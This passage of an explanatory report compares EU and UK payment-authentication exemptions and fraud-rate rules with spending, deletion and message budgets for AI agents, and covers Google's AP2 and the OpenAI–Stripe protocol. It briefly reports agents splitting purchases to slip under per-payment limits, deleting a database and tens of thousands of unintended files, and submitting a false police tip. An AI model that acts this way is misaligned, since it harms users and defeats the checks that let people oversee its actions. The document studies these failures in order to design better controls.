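| Low-risk remote payment | €100, €250 or €500 | The provider's fraud rate is low enough, and the payment shows no warning signs |

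The EU has amended the regulation since 2018, but the changes concern access to account information and the interfaces banks offer to other companies. The payment thresholds have not changed.

Several exemptions have no price limit because they depend on the recipient being familiar. A €1,200 rent payment to a trusted landlord can go through without authentication, while a €35 order from an unfamiliar shop needs either authentication or a low-risk assessment.

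### A run of €28 purchases

Suppose a customer authenticates a payment, and an agent then uses the same card to buy one €28 item after another online. Each purchase is below €30, but the regulation exempts it only if the previous purchases since the last authentication stay within the cumulative limit, so the purchase in progress doesn't count toward that limit.

A provider can choose at the outset whether its cumulative limit applies to the total amount or the number of payments, according to *Contactless payments at point of sale* by the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the technical rules. The table shows where the first check falls under each choice.

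| Purchase | Total of previous purchases | Number of previous purchases | Provider limits the total to €100 | Provider limits the number to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | €0 | 0 | Exempt | Exempt |
| 2nd | €28 | 1 | Exempt | Exempt |
| 3rd | €56 | 2 | Exempt | Exempt |
| 4th | €84 | 3 | Exempt | Exempt |
| 5th | €112 | 4 | Check | Exempt |
| 6th | €140 | 5 | | Exempt |
| 7th | €168 | 6 | | Check |

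The agent can therefore spend €112 before the first check under one choice and €168 under the other. Both counters restart after a check, so if the agent kept buying, the customer would authenticate one purchase in five under the first choice and one in seven under the second.

An agent can spend more than €100 without a check because neither limit counts the current purchase. Under the limit on the total, it could spend exactly €100 and then another €30. Under the limit on the number of purchases, it could make six purchases of €30, or €180 in all. For €1 items, the limit on the number is stricter. It requires a check at the seventh purchase, while the limit on the total allows 101 purchases first.

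A provider that chooses between the limits purchase by purchase has to authenticate the customer as soon as either limit is reached, according to the EBA's *Application of limits for Strong customer authentication (SCA) exemption*. The run of €28 purchases would then stop at the fifth.

Even this simple rule can be miscounted by one payment. In its answer on contactless payments, the EBA says a payment can be exempt if "less than five" have been made since the last check. That fits the contactless article, which doesn't use the word "previous" in its count. The article on remote payments does, and it allows up to five previous payments, so applying the EBA's wording there would move the check from the seventh purchase to the sixth.

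### What the running total prevents

An agent can easily get around a limit on each payment by splitting a purchase. If it may spend up to €30 without asking, it could split a €280 order into ten €28 orders, each of which looks harmless. The limit on the running total restricts this, whichever shops the agent uses. POLAR, which scores a sequence of actions by its weakest step, has no such protection.

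Each payment instrument, such as a card, has its own counter, which is tied to the account holder. According to the EBA's *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, another person acting for the account holder doesn't get a separate allowance. This presumably applies to agents too, although the EBA was answering a question about family accounts. But a customer with three cards has three counters, so an agent with access to all of them could spend up to €390 in total under the cumulative limit on each card.

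The exemption for low-risk payments leaves a larger gap because it has no running total. A provider that qualifies for it could exempt the fifth €28 purchase under this exemption instead. The provider then relies on its risk analysis to detect an unusual run of payments.

### Limits that depend on a provider's record

A provider can skip authentication for larger remote payments only if its fraud rate is low. The fraud-rate limits are stricter for credit transfers, which move money directly between accounts, than for card payments.

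| Largest payment the provider may exempt | Highest permitted fraud rate, cards | Highest permitted fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of unauthorized or fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, over a rolling 90 days. Fraud counts even if the provider later recovers the money. It also counts if the customer authenticated the payment, so the provider can't lower its rate by requiring authentication for risky payments.

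These thresholds keep the expected loss per payment small. If a card provider's fraud rate is exactly at the limit and applies evenly to all its payments, the expected loss on the largest exempt payment is 13 cents at €100, 15 cents at €250 and 5 cents at €500. Real fraud isn't spread evenly, so these figures are only a rough guide to how the fraud limits relate to the payment limits.

The provider also has to score each payment in real time. It can't use the exemption if it finds abnormal spending, unusual information about the device or software, signs of malware, a known fraud pattern, an abnormal location or a payee in a high-risk place. An agent that shops at night from a cloud server could easily trigger two of these, even when it's doing what its user wants.

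A provider must tell its regulator as soon as its fraud rate exceeds a limit, and must stop using the exemption in that range after two consecutive quarters above the limit. It can start again after one quarter back within the limit. Auditors check the calculation every year, and an external auditor must do so in the first year and at least every three years after that.

A host could expand an agent's freedom in the same way, starting with small changes and raising the limit as the measured miss rate falls. But the miss rate is hard to measure. Banks learn about much of their fraud because customers complain when money disappears, whereas nobody noticed the false tip to the Philadelphia police for 72 days. Measurement also takes many cases. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one unreviewed action in 10,000 is harmful, a host would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen actions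 and find no harm in any. The 52 real overeager actions in Anthropic's March test are far too few to support such a claim.

### Who pays when a provider skips the check

Under PSD2, a customer whose provider didn't require strong authentication bears no loss from an unauthorized payment, unless the customer committed the fraud. Skipping the check makes payments easier, but the company that chooses to skip it accepts the loss if the payment turns out to be unauthorized.

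A shop's provider can request an exemption, but the EBA has clarified that the payer's provider always makes the final decision. If it rejects the exemption, it either authenticates the customer or declines the payment. A provider can also ask for authentication before a customer reaches any of the limits.

Companies that make agent hosts have a weaker incentive to prevent mistakes. If a reviewer model approves a deletion it should have blocked, the user usually bears most of the loss, while the company benefits from a smoother product. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published error rates help users judge the risk, but they don't change who bears the loss.

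### Fraud figures

The EBA (2025) and the European Central Bank reported that payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. Fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all transactions. More than half of the loss came from credit transfers and about €1.3 billion from cards, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

The two authorities conclude that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, especially with cards. Comparisons between regions support this. In their 2024 report, card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication may not apply. Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) reports that the factor in the 2025 edition's cross-border comparison was 17. Other differences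 between domestic and foreign payments, such as the kinds of shops involved, may explain some of the gap.

Comparing authenticated with exempt payments directly is harder, because providers choose which payments to exempt. Silent Eight, which sells compliance software, notes that the 2025 report also found higher fraud rates for some authenticated transactions. If providers exempt the safest payments, the authenticated ones will be riskier to begin with, so the higher rates don't mean that authentication causes fraud.

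Strong authentication establishes who approved a payment, so it also doesn't help when a fraudster persuades the customer to make it. The customer supplies both proofs correctly, sees the right amount and approves it. The EBA and the European Central Bank report that this kind of manipulation is rising. Similarly, in Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved the dangerous command even though it was on the screen.

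### When a small payment changes the rules

Vixio's *EBA Publishes Latest PSD2 Q&As* describes a fraud, found by Hungary's central bank, in which the amount hardly mattered. Fraudsters with a customer's credentials made a very small first payment and, in the same step, ticked a box that added their own account to the customer's list of trusted payees. The central bank asked whether one authentication may authorize both actions, and whether the customer must be told about the second one beforehand.

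The small payment did little damage, but ticking the box removed the legal need to authenticate any later payment to that account, whatever its size. Agent hosts offer similar shortcuts. When a user approves a harmless Python command and chooses not to be asked again, the saved rule may have far greater consequences than the command.

The agreed text of the EU's new Payment Services Regulation, published by the Council of the EU (2026), requires customers to authenticate to raise a spending limit, change a password or set up a new digital version of a card. A host could likewise require stronger confirmation for any change to an agent's permissions than for the actions those permissions cover.

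### What is changing in the EU and the UK

The new regulation will replace PSD2's authentication rules, but it sets no new euro thresholds for the exemptions. It lists the criteria on which exemptions may be based: the level of fraud risk, the amount and recurrence of the payment, the channel, and whether the payer is a consumer. The EBA has a year from the regulation's entry into force to draft the detailed standards, including how to calculate fraud rates.

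None of this is law yet. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, but Parliament still had to vote. Most of the regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, so most of the new authentication rules can't apply before late 2028. An exemption for certain recurring credit transfers applies as soon as the regulation enters into force.

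The UK kept the EU's structure after Brexit and converted the amounts. *Article 16 Low-value transactions* (2021), in the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, exempts remote payments of up to £25, with a cumulative limit of £85 or five payments.

On 19 March 2026 the FCA removed its limits on contactless payments, and providers with strong fraud controls can now set their own. The old limits were £100 for one payment and £300 or five payments in a row, as FStech's *FCA moves to scrap contactless limit from early 2026* reported. According to guidance summarized by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), a significant rise in fraud could be a sign that a provider's payments no longer qualify for the exemption.

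The FCA also encourages providers to let customers choose a lower limit or turn contactless payments off (*Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits*). PowerShell similarly lets users choose the threshold for being asked to confirm an action. The British approach adapts better to inflation and new technology, but it relies on providers measuring their fraud honestly and on the regulator noticing when they don't.

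### Google's mandates for shopping agents

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is now developing it into a standard. AP2's central record is the mandate, a digitally signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay. Under *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the goods, and a separate payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the payment.

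In the simpler of AP2's two modes, the buyer is present. The merchant signs the finished order, including the price, and the agent passes it to a trusted surface, where the buyer approves it. This is a screen that must run on ordinary code, without a language model. Both mandates contain a hash of the order, a short code computed from its contents, so the hash would no longer match if the price or basket changed. This serves much the same purpose as dynamic linking.

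In the other mode, the buyer approves conditions in advance and the agent completes the purchase alone. One example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is an instruction to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The process works as follows:

1. The agent repeats back what it believes the buyer wants, and the buyer confirms it, for example with a fingerprint.
2. The buyer's conditions become an open mandate, which also names the agent's cryptographic key so that no other agent can use it.
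3. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs a closed mandate for that order with its own key.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check the closed mandate against the buyer's conditions, using ordinary code.

The conditions can include a budget, a price range, permitted payees, permitted cards, dates and rules on repeat purchases, according to a summary by Eco, a payments company. AP2 has no fixed amount above which the buyer must come back into the transaction. The merchant can bring the buyer back if it isn't sure it can meet the request, and the card issuer or another party can demand its own authentication.

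To prevent splitting, AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the merchant or payment company rejected the first attempt. An agent with a mandate for one pair of shoes under $100 therefore isn't allowed to use it to buy ten pairs. But the agent's own software has to follow this rule, and a mistake or an attack might affect that software.

A budget that covers several purchases is harder to enforce, because whoever checks the latest purchase also needs to know about the earlier ones. Farigate, which makes software for checking agents' payments, documents that its checker records AP2's budget condition as evidence but doesn't yet enforce the running total. The company that supplies the card details is probably in the best position to track the total, as long as the agent makes all its purchases through that company.

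A price cap is also hard to reconcile with European law. Dynamic linking requires a specific amount and payee, and an instruction to spend up to $100 at any suitable shop specifies neither. A European bank would probably have to find an exemption or ask the buyer to authenticate the final order. The new regulation allows recurring credit transfers of varying amounts if the customer has authenticated an agreement that explains when the amounts can vary. But that agreement is with a particular payee, so it doesn't cover purchases where the agent chooses the shop.

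### OpenAI, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. In its original form, the buyer confirms each purchase, and the agent's host then obtains a payment token, a substitute for the card number. The token works for one merchant and one checkout, up to a maximum amount, and then expires, so a later fault in the agent or the merchant's software couldn't use it to pay for a second order. The token is more like a bank's authentication code than a budget, because the buyer has to confirm every purchase.

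Visa and Mastercard announced their agent programmes in April 2025. Both give an approved agent its own token in place of the customer's card number, so the card issuer can tell the agent's purchases from the customer's. Visa described spending limits and conditions that the customer sets. A card network is well placed to enforce a limit on an agent's total spending because it handles payments to many merchants, while a shop has records only of its own orders.

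### What a price leaves out

The amount of a payment is only a rough measure of how much the user could lose. A refundable €450 hotel room costs nothing if the agent cancels it in time, while a €28 gift card may be impossible to return. A host that asks for confirmation only above €30 would ask about the hotel room but not the gift card.

A purchase within the price limit can also be the wrong one. In another of AP2's examples, the buyer wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. An agent that bought two tickets for the wrong night at $480 each would stay within the limit. AP2's conditions can catch this mistake if they include the date, but someone has to turn the buyer's request into conditions that a program can check, which isn't easy for a phrase like "near the main stage".

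Such mistakes also would not affect the limits that providers earn, because the fraud rate counts only unauthorized or fraudulent payments, and a wrong order from an agent with real permission may be neither. A bank could keep its right to exempt payments up to €500 even if its agents bought the wrong tickets every day.

Small payments can also have effects beyond the amount paid. Ordering a €3 item gives a stranger the user's name and home address. A €1 trial subscription may commit the user to monthly payments. European law handles the subscription better than a simple price limit would, because it requires the customer to authenticate the first of a series of equal payments, however small.

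### Budgets in other units

Most consequential actions by agents have no price. The request that deleted PocketOS's database and the tip to the Philadelphia police were both free. A host can still keep a running total of something other than money.

The amount the user would lose if the agent cancelled all its purchases may be a better basis for a spending limit than the price. The table compares a €30 limit on each for three consecutive purchases, using invented prices.

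| Purchase | Price | Loss if cancelled | Limit of €30 on the price | Limit of €30 on total losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable hotel room | €450 | €0 | Asks | Runs, total €0 |
| Train ticket with a cancellation fee | €60 | €10 | Asks | Runs, total €10 |
| Gift card | €28 | €28 | Runs | Asks, since the total would be €38 |

This limit interrupts the user only for the purchase that can't be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi's policy, which lets compensable actions run within an agreed budget, would work in much the same way. But the host needs reliable refund terms, and a cancellation is free only if someone notices the mistake before the deadline.

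For files, the host could count deletions against a budget. The developer whose test folder contained links expected the agent to delete about 7,300 files, and it deleted about 55,550. A budget of 8,000 would have stopped it after at most 8,000 live files, instead of the reported 48,218. That would still be a serious loss. A budget also works when the agent deletes files in many small commands whose previews each look normal.

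For messages, counting new recipients is more useful than counting emails, because replies in an existing conversation are rarely a problem. For data, the host could count the customer records that leave the company's systems. The program that keeps the count has to be outside the agent's control and cover every route, since an agent that can run `curl` could otherwise send messages without using the email tool.

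If files, messages and money each have their own limit, an agent can use up all of them in one session, deleting 8,000 files, writing to five strangers and spending €30. A single budget would prevent this, but someone would have to decide how many deleted files are equivalent to one email. Separate limits are easier to explain, and a host can lower all of them for an agent that has used up one.

How a budget restarts also matters. A bank's counter returns to zero only after the customer supplies two proofs of identity. If an agent's counter returned to zero whenever the user clicked "approve", a tired user could renew the budget repeatedly without much thought. Requiring a fingerprint or a code on a separate device would make renewal more deliberate, though it wouldn't guarantee that the user had read the list of the agent's actions.

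Budgets work best against harm that builds up through many small actions and are little use against a single severe action. The PocketOS agent deleted one storage volume, and the false tip was one form submission. A budget on such actions would have helped only if it were set to zero, which means asking a person every time.
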